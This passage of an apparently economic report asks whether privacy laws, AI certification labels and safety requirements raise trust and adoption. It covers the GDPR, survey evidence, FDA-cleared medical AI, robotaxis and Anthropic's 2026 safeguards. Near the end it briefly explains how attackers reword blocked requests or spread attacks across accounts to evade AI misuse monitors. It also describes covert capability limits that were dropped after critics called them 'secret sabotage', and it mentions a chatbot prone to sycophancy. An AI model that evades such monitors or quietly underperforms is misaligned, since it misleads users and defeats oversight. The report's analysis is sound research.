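Consent laws seem to have affected testing partly by burdening hospitals, which became less likely to offer the tests. Control laws did not make hospitals more likely to offer them, so the increase probably came from patients who felt reassured. The effects were larger for people with a family history of cancer, who had more to lose from disclosure. Miller and Tucker found no similar effects on flu jabs or HIV tests. The increase counts as adoption in the strict sense, because every hospital in a state had to follow the same law and the total number of tests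 rose. However, 0.54% of the sample is only about 440 people, so the exact percentages are very uncertain.

Anti-discrimination laws surprisingly had no effect, even though they address the harm that patients presumably fear most. Miller and Tucker point out that such laws can reassure only people who know about them and expect the authorities to enforce them. The laws also let insurers and employers receive the data and restrict only what they do with it.

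### Did the GDPR raise trust?

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect on 25 May 2018. It covers any organisation that handles the personal data of EU residents, wherever it is based. It gives people rights to see, correct and delete their data, and regulators can impose fines of up to €20 million or 4% of annual revenue, whichever is larger. Its preamble gives the need for trust in the digital economy as a reason for strong rules.

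The dataset *Trust, Privacy & Data Sharing* comes from an online survey of about 2,000 people in Germany, conducted in April 2018, just before the GDPR took effect, and again in July and October. Respondents said how much they trusted Google, Facebook, the national statistics office and university researchers with their data. The October survey also included an experiment in which people read either an extract from the GDPR or a text on airline passengers' rights, then answered questions about trust again. Neither the trend across the surveys nor the experiment supported the idea that the law had raised trust.

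Only about 41% of answers across the three surveys showed any real understanding of what the law contained. The respondents were volunteers from an online panel. The last survey came only five months after the law took effect, so trust could have risen later. Germany also already had strict data protection rules. Trust is also different from use, because people often keep giving data to companies they distrust when they see no good alternative.

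Critics have sometimes claimed more than the evidence supports. ITIF (2019) cited a survey in which Europeans' trust in the internet was at its lowest in a decade, and concluded that the GDPR had no impact on trust. But trust might have fallen further without the law, especially after the news in March 2018 that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had misused the data of millions of Facebook users.

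### Apps and data after the GDPR

In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. The store had 2.8 million apps at the end of 2017. That number fell by almost a third within a year, and the rate of new launches fell by 47%. Most of the apps that left had few users. The missing new apps may have mattered more, because the number of apps that reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations fell nearly as much as the total number of launches. Developers apparently could not predict which apps would succeed, so the law discouraged future successes along with failures. Using a model of the app market, Janßen and colleagues estimate that the GDPR would reduce total app use by about 31% in the long run.

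Computer scientists at the University of Oxford (2022) objected that Google had caused much of the fall itself by starting a large purge of outdated and low-quality apps. They pointed out that the Play Store lost 116,654 apps on a single day in March 2018, almost two months before the law took effect. Apple's store had no comparable collapse, and app downloads rose by about 16% in the year to late 2018.

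This objection is strong against the figure for departures but weaker against the figure for launches. Janßen and colleagues found that new apps also fell by about half in Apple's store, which Google's purge cannot explain. Launches had begun to fall in 2017, and developers had known since 2016 that the law was coming, so the timing fits either an early reaction to the GDPR or some other cause. The law applied to any developer with European users, which leaves no clean comparison group. The 31% figure comes from a simulation based on the number of user ratings, not from measured app use. Downloads might have grown faster without the law, so their growth doesn't settle the matter.

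In *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (2024, revised February 2026), Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues used seven years of records from a global cloud computing provider to compare EU firms with similar American firms. The EU firms stored 26% less data and processed 15% less. The researchers estimate that the law had the same effect as a 22% rise in the cost of data, but raised total production costs by only 0.1 to 0.6%.

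If the GDPR had made customers much more willing to share information, firms might have held more data. They held less, but the law was partly meant to have that effect, and a firm can delete data it never needed without giving up a useful technology. The records also come from one provider, so they would miss any data that firms moved elsewhere.

A privacy law that applies to every company can still shift business from some sellers to others. Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues tracked more than 110,000 websites for 18 months in *European Privacy Law and Global Markets for Data* and found that the sites reduced their connections to outside web technology providers. Most of those providers lost market share, while Google, the largest, gained. So under a general law, no company can stand out by being the only one covered, but the company that customers think is most likely to comply can still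 have an advantage.

### What the successful laws had in common

In these studies, only funded consent rules for exchanges and laws giving patients control over their genetic data were associated with more use. Two cases are too few to establish a rule, but these laws differ from the others in ways that make economic sense.

A safeguard can change a buyer's mind only if the buyer has heard of it. Patients at research hospitals attend a counselling session before a genetic test, and the counsellor may well explain who can see the results. Someone installing an app in 2018 had no such help and, judging by the German survey, probably had only a vague idea of what the GDPR required.

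The burden of a safeguard also needs to fall on someone who gains from it, unless someone else takes on that burden. Hospitals with electronic records had to get permission and lost some of the benefit of sharing, while the safeguard protected patients, who rarely choose a hospital for its software. States that funded exchanges took on part of the hospitals' burden. Control over genetic data apparently placed little burden on hospitals, since it did not reduce the supply of tests. The GDPR left app developers to pay for compliance. In a survey of 650 German developers by Janßen and colleagues, 38% of those who relied on advertising reported lower revenue.

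Legal certainty matters most to small sellers, who cannot easily afford lawyers. More than a third of the German developers said they did not know enough about the details of the GDPR, and one in seven had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs. One had removed several small apps that may have been safe, to avoid the risk of breaking a law that seemed unclear.

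## What people say and do when AI comes with safeguards

Privacy laws are old enough for economists to compare places that have them with places that don't. Most rules written for AI are too new for that, so people who argue that such rules would speed up adoption rely mainly on opinion surveys. Large majorities in these surveys say safeguards would make them trust or use AI more. But hundreds of millions of people already use AI without those safeguards. Experiments that give people AI systems with and without labels or quality ratings are a better test, and their results are mixed.

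### What the surveys asked

The Tech Policy Design Institute, a think tank in Canberra, asked most directly about use, in a nationally representative survey of more than 2,300 Australians. Lagonsin (2026) reported the results in *Australians back AI rules as trust gap remains wide*. Seventy per cent said they would use AI more if strong rules were in place. Nearly half said they were open to using AI but were waiting for safeguards, and another 40% had already adopted it but would feel more comfortable if governance improved. Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for technology, launched the institute's report with a speech, *Australian's attitudes to AI, trust and regulation*, in which he said there was no trade-off between safety and wide use. He added that the government had decided against a central AI authority and would rely on existing regulators.

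Most other surveys ask about trust or comfort instead of use. In *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, a University of Melbourne and KPMG study, Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) found that 83% of Australians would be more willing to trust AI systems that came with assurances, such as monitoring for accuracy and adherence to international standards. According to Noetel (2026), nine in ten Australians in a 2025 University of Queensland survey said that safeguards such as mandatory testing, independent audits and incident reporting would increase their trust.

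In Britain, 72% of people in a 2024 survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of technology, said that laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI. That was up ten percentage points from 2022–23, as Parker (2025) of the institute notes in *Great (public) expectations*. Australia's privacy regulator asked about use rather than comfort, but its question covered digital services in general. Of the 1,511 people it surveyed, 68% said they would be more likely to use a service if they knew it handled their data fairly and responsibly, Cyber Daily reported.

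### Problems with the question

The "strong rules" in such a question work perfectly, like the premium watermelons in Bai's survey. Respondents also don't have to imagine drawbacks such as a higher price, a long wait or a product that its maker withholds from their country. Almost anyone who would like AI to be safer can say yes, including people who already use it every day and wouldn't change their habits. Saying yes is also a way to support regulation, which 85% of the institute's respondents did. And using AI "more" could mean asking a chatbot one extra question each month.

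When a survey mentions that safeguards may slow AI down, most people accept this. In late 2025 the Ada Lovelace Institute polled 1,928 British adults, and 89% agreed that companies should not release AI products "until they are proved to be safe, even if this slows things down". The Safe AI Campaign's *Australian attitudes towards AI regulation* (2026) reports an online survey of 2,010 Australian adults in January 2026. In that survey, 36% preferred strict rules that limit risk even if they slow innovation, up from 28% five months earlier, while 53% preferred a balance between protection and innovation. People who choose strict rules are willing to see AI spread more slowly in return for protection, which is reasonable but is not evidence that rules would lead to more use.

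Respondents also learn about the imaginary safeguard from the question, whereas many people never hear of the real ones. Gillespie and colleagues found that 90% of Australians did not know of any AI policy, regulation or law in their country. Only 9% of people in the Safe AI Campaign's survey had heard of the government's AI Safety Institute or its National AI Plan. The state laws against genetic discrimination may have failed to increase testing because many people had not heard of them.

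The number of people who say they are waiting is also hard to take literally. In the January survey, 58% of Australians already used AI for work or personal purposes and 38% used it for neither. In May, nearly half said they were waiting to start, which is more than the share who did not use AI in January. The two samples may have differed, but some of those who said they were waiting were probably already using AI, perhaps for some tasks and not others.

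### Use without trust

AI has spread quickly without the safeguards that people ask for. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* reports on a survey of 1,330 American adults in February and March of that year. Two-thirds had used AI at least a few times in the past month, but only 17% expected it to have a positive effect on the country over the next ten years, and 65% said the government had done too little to regulate it. In Australia, half the population used AI regularly and 36% were willing to trust it, according to Gillespie and colleagues. Only 4% of people in a survey by the country's privacy regulator felt they could trust AI companies.

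Many people also get round the safeguards they already have. Almost half of the Australian employees who used AI at work told Gillespie and colleagues that they had broken their employer's AI rules, for example by uploading sensitive company information to free public tools.

The buying rule from the first section helps explain why people use something they distrust. The buyer in that example needed to be at least 73% sure the product was good, because she would lose 200 if it was bad. Someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe risks much less. If she would lose only 5 from a bad answer and nothing else changes, she will use the chatbot as long as she thinks the chance of a good answer is above 24%.

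People may also distrust AI companies, or worry about jobs and fake videos, without doubting the answers AI gives them. In the Safe AI Campaign's survey, 83% of people who used AI called its answers mostly or highly reliable. An audit might ease their wider worries without changing how much they use a chatbot.

The growth of AI shows that low trust in it has not kept most people away, but use might have grown even faster with safeguards.

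### Who may really be waiting

The surveys could still be right about people who do not use AI. The share of Australians who used it rose only from 57% to 58% between August 2025 and January 2026. Among non-users, 80% thought AI was arriving too fast, compared with 52% of users. But some people stay away for reasons that no safeguard would address, such as seeing no use for AI. When the researchers asked everyone to name its biggest benefit, 21% said there was none or were unsure. Age also matters a great deal, since 77% of people under 30 used AI and only 27% of those aged 60 or over did.

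Safeguards might also matter more for high-stakes tasks. In *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023) asked 302 Swiss adults to rate, from 0 to 100, how willing they would be to use various AI systems. The average was 72 for choosing music, planning a route or comparing prices, but 53 for medical diagnosis, hiring or loan decisions. Some people still use AI when the stakes are high, though. In the Australian survey, 29% of AI users said they asked it for health advice.

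Organisations that answer for other people's safety have more reason to wait. Parker mentions a study of British family doctors in which a large majority saw the lack of regulatory oversight as a barrier to using AI. She also says that many police forces have held back from newer biometric technology, such as facial recognition, because the law is unclear about what they may do. A doctor or police force may face blame or a lawsuit if the technology harms someone, and clear rules reduce that risk, much as consent laws may have done for the American health exchanges. However, Parker's institute wants stronger regulation, and her examples describe what professionals say is holding them back, not what happened after a rule was introduced.

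### Certification labels

Scharowski and colleagues also tested whether a label would make people more willing to use AI. After the first ratings, they introduced participants to the Digital Trust Label, a real Swiss certificate. Companies earn it by passing an audit against 35 criteria for security, data protection, reliability and fair treatment of users. Participants then rated the same AI systems again, this time assuming the systems had earned the label. Willingness to use AI rose by 8.4 points for high-stakes tasks and 4.6 points for low-stakes ones.

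But the same people gave both sets of ratings, and the label was the only obvious change, so they could easily guess what the researchers hoped to find. No group rated the systems twice without seeing the label. Only 55% of participants thought the label dealt with their concerns. In separate interviews, some people said the label did not show how accurate an AI system was and could encourage "blind trust".

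Later studies found smaller effects or none. In *In seal we trust?*, Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues (2024) found that seals generally did not increase people's trust in AI systems, except among those who trusted the organisation that issued the seal. Participants most wanted seals for formal verification, the kind they understood least. Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a system has a certain property for every possible input, for example that an automated financial adviser always recommends low-risk investments to cautious customers.

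Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025) tested such a proof in *Formal verification for robo-advisors*. They asked 520 people to imagine that they had inherited money and could hand some of it to an adviser. The adviser was either a plain automated one, an automated one certified by a reliable agency, a formally verified one, or a certified human. The form of assurance made almost no difference to how much people trusted the adviser or how much they invested. The median investment was higher with the verified adviser, but the abstract gives medians of €50,000 and €65,000 for people who had only €10,000 to invest, so the size of the difference is unclear. Trust changed far more when participants learned whether the investment had succeeded or failed.

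Wording alone may improve people's impression of AI without changing their specific judgements. In *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"*, Dorsch and Deroy (2024) gave 478 people guidelines for either "trustworthy" or "reliable" AI in cars. Calling the AI "trustworthy" made people see it as easier to use and more benevolent, but did not significantly change how they judged particular situations.

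The newest test of labels is the most favourable to the claim. In *Beyond Black Boxes*, de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026) asked people to rate, from 1 to 7, whether they intended to use invented AI systems, such as one that screens job applications. A label raised the average rating by 1.1 points in a study of 128 people and by more than 2 points in a second study of 232, both recruited through social media and direct messages. In the third study, which had a more representative sample of 846 people, nearly all living in Britain, the gain was about 0.6 points.

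In the third study, each participant rated two AI systems. In one group, one of the two systems had the label, and in the other group neither did.

| Average intention to use (1 to 7) | One system labelled | Neither labelled |
|---|---|---|
| System that had the label in the first group | 4.04 | 3.40 |
| System that never had the label | 3.03 | 3.32 |

The label moved people from slight reluctance to indifference about using the labeled system. It also made them less willing to use the other system, which offset nearly half of the gain. Some of the label's effect therefore looks like a shift in demand from one system to the other.

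The comparison may also exaggerate the remaining effect of certificates. De Almeida and colleagues told everyone that some AI systems had earned a certificate and said when a system had not. People may be less willing to use an AI system after reading that it lacks a certificate than they would be if no certificates existed. The study can show that people are more willing to use a labelled system than an unlabelled one, but researchers would also need a group that had never heard of the labels to find out whether they increase the use of AI.

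The measured effect of a label can also depend on whether researchers ask people for their opinion or watch how they respond. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested warnings on a chatbot prone to flattering and agreeing with its users. Each of the 2,610 participants saw no label, a notice that the chatbot was an AI, a warning that it was sycophantic, or a warning that also described how this could affect them. The two warnings slightly reduced trust in the chatbot and people's stated likelihood of returning to it, but had little effect on how far its advice influenced them. A reassuring label might likewise change people's opinions of an AI system more than their response to its advice.

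### Choosing an AI system for money

In the experiment by Erlei and colleagues, introduced in the first section, each participant made 30 decisions with money at stake. Three, six or nine of the ten AI systems on offer were bad. Some people had no information about the systems, and others saw the imperfect accuracy label. Another group faced nine bad systems but also saw the quality of each system's data, which revealed the one good system.

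Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%, so one can calculate from the design how often an AI system would be right for someone who chose sensibly. The last column combines people who had no information with people who saw the accuracy label, because the label did not significantly change how often people used AI.

| Bad systems out of ten | AI right if chosen blindly | AI right if chosen with the label | Decisions handed to AI |
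|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 68% | 81% | 60% |
| 6 | 45% | 65% | 48% |
| 9 | 23% | 34% | 33% |
| 9, with full information | 23% | 90% | 58% |

A participant with the expected accuracy of 55% who wanted to earn as much as possible would hand over every decision when AI was more accurate than that, and none when it was less accurate. But participants used AI too little when most systems were good and too much when most were bad. They also overestimated the number of bad systems when there were three and underestimated it when there were six or nine, and their guesses did not improve much with practice.

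The accuracy label helped AI users choose better systems. With three bad systems, they earned about 36 more coins per set of ten decisions, out of a possible 300, and with six bad systems about 24 more. With nine bad systems, the gain was too small to distinguish from chance.

The gain from full information is the best evidence from these AI experiments that removing doubt increases use. But it came in a market where nine out of ten systems were bad, and the information was free and perfectly reliable. Even then, people used AI only about as much as they did when most systems were good and they had a partial label or no information. The group with full information also had only 30 members, compared with 50 in each of the others. On average, its members earned 147 coins (almost a fifth) less than they would have by handing over everything.

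People seem to have kept so many decisions for themselves more from overconfidence or a wish to stay in control than from the kind of fear safeguards could remove. Participants' general willingness to take risks made no detectable difference to how often they used AI, and those who knew more about a task, or were more interested in technology, used it less.

The experiment leaves out much of what happens in a real market. The ten systems changed after every decision, so none could build a reputation, and the cost of using one never rose to cover the expense of providing the information. A wrong answer cost participants only a few pence. People might value assurance more if a mistake could lose them a job or harm their health.

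### Managers who learn about new rules

Consumers in surveys think about how a rule would protect them, while managers have to think about complying with it. In *How Would AI Regulation Change Firms' Behavior?*, Lee, Larsen and colleagues (2019) ran an online experiment with more than a thousand American managers in healthcare, transport and retail. Some managers, chosen at random, first read about one kind of regulation: a proposed general law on algorithms, the plans of their industry's regulator, existing laws on liability and discrimination, or California's new privacy law. All of the managers then answered questions about their plans for AI.

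Managers who read about the general law were willing to use AI in about 16% fewer of their business processes. Reading about rules for a particular industry had a smaller effect. Companies with revenue below $10 million cut their plans more than larger ones did. Managers also considered safety more important after reading about regulation. Those who read about the general law put three percentage points more of their AI budget into planning, mostly taken from staff training and AI purchases. Cuéllar, Larsen and colleagues (2022) later published the experiment in a journal as *Does Information About AI Regulation Change Manager Evaluation of Ethical Concerns*.

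These results go against the claim that safeguards speed up adoption, but they test only part of it. The managers learned about new duties but heard nothing about AI products becoming safer or customers becoming more willing to use them. A reminder of coming rules may also cause more uncertainty than the rules do once companies have learned to follow them. And the managers answered before ChatGPT existed, when few companies had much experience with AI.

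The managers, too, reported only their plans. In *Beliefs about Bots* (2025), researchers told German tax advisers how far AI could automate their profession's work. The advisers changed their beliefs and their plans to adopt AI, but the researchers found no effect on the job vacancies the advisers posted between April and August 2025. The information wasn't about safeguards, and hiring is an indirect sign of AI use. Still, the 16% drop in the American managers' plans may have led to a much smaller drop in use, and many of the Australians who said they would use AI more under strong rules might not have done so.

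## Safeguards and sales in actual AI markets

Companies already sell AI medical software, robotaxi rides and language models for business under safety requirements, so billing records, ride counts and sales figures can show what customers do, not just what they plan to do. A 2026 dispute between the AI company Anthropic and the Pentagon adds a case in which a single safeguard drove some customers away and attracted others. None of these markets can be compared with an otherwise identical one that lacks the safeguard, so the safeguard's effects are hard to separate from those of price, performance and publicity.

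### Medical devices

Under FDA rules, software that helps doctors diagnose patients is a medical device, and companies need the agency's permission to sell it. By September 2026 the FDA's list of AI-enabled devices had 1,614 entries, up from 1,451 a year earlier, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*. Most are for radiology, such as programs that mark possible bleeds on brain scans. *AI Innovation and Firm Performance in the Medical Device Industry* (2026) uses an earlier version of the list, in which 956 of 1,247 devices were for radiology. About 94% of the 1,247 reached the market through the 510(k) route, in which a company shows that its device is equivalent to one already on sale. A device with no equivalent faces a stricter review, according to *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical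 Use*.

Doctors seldom bill for using AI medical devices. A few of these products have their own codes on American insurance claims. In *Characterizing the Clinical Adoption of Medical AI Devices through U.S. Insurance Claims*, Wu and colleagues (2024) searched 11 billion claims from January 2018 to June 2023. The FDA had cleared more than 500 AI devices by then, but only two kinds appeared in more than 10,000 claims: those that assess coronary artery disease and those that look for eye damage from diabetes.

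Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Software Among Commercially Insured Populations*, looked for 11 kinds of AI service in the records of 16 million adults with private insurance. Between 2018 and 2023, doctors used these services 14,133 times on 8,272 patients, or about one adult in 1,900. Yearly use rose about twentyfold, from 335 to 6,939. But three-quarters of all uses over the period were of one service, which estimates from a CT scan how well blood flows through narrowed heart arteries.

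Claims data miss a lot of AI use. Most AI devices have no billing code, and a hospital that buys one from its own budget bills for the scan as usual. Zhang and colleagues note that their count excludes AI inside scanners and software that hospitals install on their own systems. The low totals therefore show that separate payment for medical AI is rare, but actual use must be higher.

Payment probably explains why one service dominates. In 2018 Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older Americans, set a payment rate for the heart-scan service, making it the first AI software Medicare covered, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Medicare* (2024). The FDA had allowed the company HeartFlow to sell it since 2014. Medicare may have chosen a service that already had good evidence and interested doctors, so payment was perhaps not the only cause of its success. But *Why AI Is Good for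 Our Health but May Hurt Our Wallets* (2024) argues that most other AI tools bring a hospital a new cost and no new revenue. Software that writes up a doctor's conversation with a patient is one example, because no insurer regards it as medical care.

The evidence behind a clearance is also thin. Public information about how companies tested their AI devices on patients is patchy, and proof that a device resembles an older one does not show that it improves anyone's health. Approval for a second disease raised a drug's use by about a quarter, but that kind of approval normally follows large trials, so it gives a doctor much more reason to change her mind than a 510(k) clearance does.

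A second safety requirement, review by a professional, affects how hospitals fit the software into their work. *When Better Artificial Intelligence Widens the Adoption Gap in Health Care* (2026) models a payer, such as an insurer, that decides which cases to cover with AI. A rule sets the share of those cases that a professional must still review for a fee. Suppose a radiologist's report on a chest X-ray costs $20 and an AI reading costs $5. If a radiologist must report on every X-ray, the AI adds $5 to the bill. It saves money only if radiologists review fewer than three-quarters of the X-rays. In the model, the best share for patients depends on how capable the AI is, so a fixed rule that suits a weak system could hold back a much better one.

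Differences between hospitals support the view that clearance is not the main constraint. FDA clearance applies to every US hospital, but *Characterizing industry payments for FDA-approved AI medical devices* reports that rural hospitals, non-teaching hospitals and hospitals in poorer areas use AI devices less. These hospitals presumably lack money and technical staff, which stricter or looser FDA rules would not change.

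The Safe AI Campaign's survey found that many people ask AI for health advice, although as of September 2026 the FDA had authorised no device that uses generative AI, the technology behind chatbots. Patients can easily ask a question without the FDA's judgement, but hospitals need that judgement when they make diagnoses. Clearance made it legal to sell AI devices to hospitals, but there is little sign that it created much demand for them.

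### Robotaxis

A company that wants to charge passengers for driverless rides in California needs permits from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles and its Public Utilities Commission. In August 2023 the commission let Cruise, which General Motors controlled, and Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet, sell rides throughout San Francisco at any hour.

On 2 October 2023 a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car struck her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Three weeks later the Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits, saying that its cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise stopped its driverless rides in every city, and General Motors ended its funding for the robotaxi business in December 2024.

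Waymo kept its permits and grew quickly. It gave about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024, 250,000 in April 2025 and more than half a million by November 2026. The permit system may have helped by removing Cruise, which had the worse record, before it ruined the reputation of all robotaxis, much as a strict test removes lemons from a market. But Waymo was also adding cars and cities, and the number of cars limits how many rides it can sell. It might have grown just as fast if Cruise had stayed, although some of its San Francisco passengers would certainly have ridden with Cruise instead.

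A comparison between states gives less support to the claim that safeguards speed up adoption. Arizona imposed few special rules on driverless cars, and Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in October 2020. California first let a company charge for driverless rides in June 2022, when it permitted Cruise to run a night-time service in part of San Francisco. Phoenix also has wide roads and dry weather, so the difference in rules may not explain the whole gap of more than a year and a half.

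Waymo can show doubtful passengers the strongest safety record in the industry. It analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found that its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). The company did this analysis itself, but the sample is very large. A crash record is not a safety requirement, and Waymo would want a good one even without permits. But permits make a bad record much more damaging to a company, as Cruise discovered.

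On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several had entered a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions. It then paused driverless freeway rides across the country, for the second time that year, but continued to operate on city streets. By the end of the month it had also issued two safety recalls and had no fix yet for one of the problems, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

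The ban reduces use in the short run, but it could still increase use over several years. Suppose that freeway trips make up 10% of 500,000 weekly rides, that the ban lasts six months, and that none of those passengers accepts a slower route. Waymo would lose 1.3 million rides. If a serious freeway accident closed the whole service for a year, it would lose 26 million. With these invented figures, the ban increases expected rides if it lowers the chance of such a closure by more than five percentage points. The ban does not need to increase ridership to be justified, because a robotaxi on a freeway can also injure road workers and other drivers.

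### Why businesses buy Claude

Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, has built much of its public identity on safety. Kahn (2025), in *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’*, reports that this helps it sell to large companies. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said, "Businesses value trust and reliability." Many customers think Claude is harder to trick into revealing company secrets or producing hate speech, and Kahn adds that independent safety tests support the customers' view. An executive at the software company Salesforce told Kahn that its clients, especially in finance and health care, pushed it to work more closely with Anthropic because they considered Claude more secure than its competitors.

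Kahn's article also contains plenty of evidence for other explanations. He writes that Claude won business customers largely because it was better at the tasks they cared about, above all writing software. The design company Figma, which had built earlier AI features on OpenAI's models, chose Claude for a product that turns written instructions into working apps because Claude wrote better code. Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, switched some office features to Claude after finding that it handled spreadsheets and presentations better.

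Distribution also helped. Amazon had committed $8 billion to Anthropic and built Claude into its cloud service, the largest in the world, so many companies could use Claude where they already kept their data. The consulting firms Deloitte and Cognizant were helping to sell it to their clients.

Rival models were considerably cheaper than Anthropic's. Most of Kahn's examples suggest that customers who paid more for Claude valued its accuracy on important tasks. By June 2026, some buyers were objecting to the cost. Matt Rogers, who runs the company Mill, called the risk that businesses would switch to cheaper models "existential", according to Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026).

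Part of the disagreement is about what safety means. Kate Jensen, who heads Anthropic's business in the Americas, said customers mainly care whether the model follows instructions and rarely makes things up. In the buying rule, this kind of safety raises the buyer's estimate of the chance that the product is good. Refusing to help someone make a biological weapon protects the public, but the bank or design company that pays for Claude gains little from it. Good sales of a reliable product therefore do not show that customers will pay for safeguards that mainly protect the public.

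Market share figures also need careful reading. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimated in a widely quoted survey that Anthropic had about a third of the business market, OpenAI 25% and Google about 20%. OpenAI disputed the numbers, noting that it had more than a million business customers. Other data still put Anthropic ahead. In 2025 Anthropic told investors that it earned $3.1 billion from selling direct access to its models, and OpenAI reported $2.9 billion. In April 2026 Anthropic also passed OpenAI in number of business customers in data from Ramp, which sells company payment cards and expense software.

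None of these figures separates market expansion from business stealing. Figma was already using AI when it chose Claude, so that sale was business stealing. The best candidates for market expansion are Salesforce's clients in finance and health care, some of whom might have used no AI at all without a model they considered secure. But the executive said they preferred Claude to its competitors, which is a choice between brands.

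### A safeguard that customers refused

Customers' reactions to a safeguard Anthropic added to its best model in 2026 provide a more direct test. When it released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, Anthropic required every business user to let it keep all their requests and the model's answers for 30 days. Many large companies had contracts for zero data retention, under which Anthropic stored nothing. The new rule overrode those contracts for Fable 5, with no way to opt out, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*.

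The stated purpose of data retention was safety, though it sounds more like a threat to privacy. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that an attacker can spread a cyberattack over many sessions and accounts so that no single request looks suspicious. Another attacker may reword a blocked request hundreds of times until one version gets through. Monitoring software can catch these patterns only if someone keeps the data long enough to compare requests. The software can also detect thieves using a customer's stolen login details, which benefits the customer.

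The critic Ben Thompson was more suspicious in Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*. He thought the data were so useful for improving Claude that Anthropic would eventually train on them unless it lost many customers. He also noted that Anthropic had not given the data to an outside company to hold. Anthropic said it would use the data only for safety.

Customers disliked the rule, whatever the reason for it. Many businesses declined to use Fable 5, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models with secret puzzles, refused to run its verified tests on the model because Anthropic would have kept the questions. Law firms, hospitals and banks have strict duties of confidentiality, and stored data can leak or end up in court.

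In an August risk report, Anthropic called its data-logging rule essential but predicted that it would be unpopular and could hurt the business, "especially if competitors do not follow", as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). On 19 August OpenAI announced an alternative in which software looks for misuse across a customer's requests and sends OpenAI only a label for the type of activity, not the text.

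Anthropic then changed the design when it launched Fable 5.1, announcing that customers would be able to store the 30 days of data on servers they controlled and that warnings of misuse would go to their own staff. Until that system was ready, eligible customers could use the models with no data retention. Bonifacic (2026) reports in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* that the customer-held version was available by 23 November.

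The safeguard had burdened buyers, while much of the benefit went to potential victims of cyberattacks. The buying rule implies that such a safeguard will reduce sales, and more so when customers can switch to a seller that doesn't have it. In its first form, the safeguard probably led businesses to switch to OpenAI or stay on older Claude models, which would not necessarily reduce the total use of AI.

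The redesign suggests that some of the burden came from how Anthropic had built the safeguard. One customer said on Anthropic's website that holding its own data let it use AI in parts of its business where it previously could not. That would expand the market, but Anthropic chose which comments to publish. The extra use would also come from protecting the customer's privacy, which the original safeguard against misuse had weakened. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had published an independent audit when it announced its system, so outsiders could not tell whether the customer-friendly versions caught as many attacks.

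Without data on individual customers, nobody outside Anthropic can say how many sales it lost because of the retention rule. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, notes that Anthropic discusses the rule in the prospectus for its stock market listing. He reports that third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, up 45% from the previous quarter, which was a slowdown by Anthropic's standards. Retention is one of several causes he mentions, along with customers' dislike of some of Anthropic's other models, OpenAI's release of a strong rival, and the summer, when some people think businesses use less AI. Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention* names price as the other big complaint besides retention.

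### Weaker answers, withdrawn models and a cancelled release

Fable 5 had a second safeguard that customers could notice. Separate AI systems check each request, and if a request seems to involve hacking, biology, chemistry or an attempt to copy the model's abilities, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and the user sees a notice. Anthropic said at launch that the switch occurred in fewer than 5% of sessions, but admitted that the checks were stricter than it would like and would sometimes catch harmless requests.

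This affected some customers much more than others. A software company might rarely see the weaker model, while a biology laboratory would see it for most of its biology work and would be paying for a model it could hardly use. In August Anthropic narrowed the biology checks, which reduced these switches by about 85% in its tests, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). As with data retention, the first version of the safeguard burdened customers more than it had to, and Anthropic said it had accepted this to release the model sooner.

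A third safeguard was hidden from users. Anthropic had planned to make Fable 5 less effective at helping people build advanced language models, because it worried about speeding up AI development elsewhere. It estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that AI researchers and developers accused the company of "secret sabotage", and that it dropped the hidden limits. Such requests now go openly to Opus 4.8. Even if a hidden limit affects few requests, it creates the kind of information asymmetry that safeguards usually reduce, because every customer in the field has reason to wonder whether a poor answer is deliberate.

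The effect of these safeguards on Anthropic's sales depends on what the company would have done without them. They reduced use of Fable 5 somewhat compared with an unrestricted release. But Anthropic had given its previous model of this class, Mythos Preview, only to selected organisations, and had said it would offer such abilities to everyone only when its safeguards were strong enough. If it meant this, the safeguards made the general release possible, and almost all use of Fable 5 depends on them.

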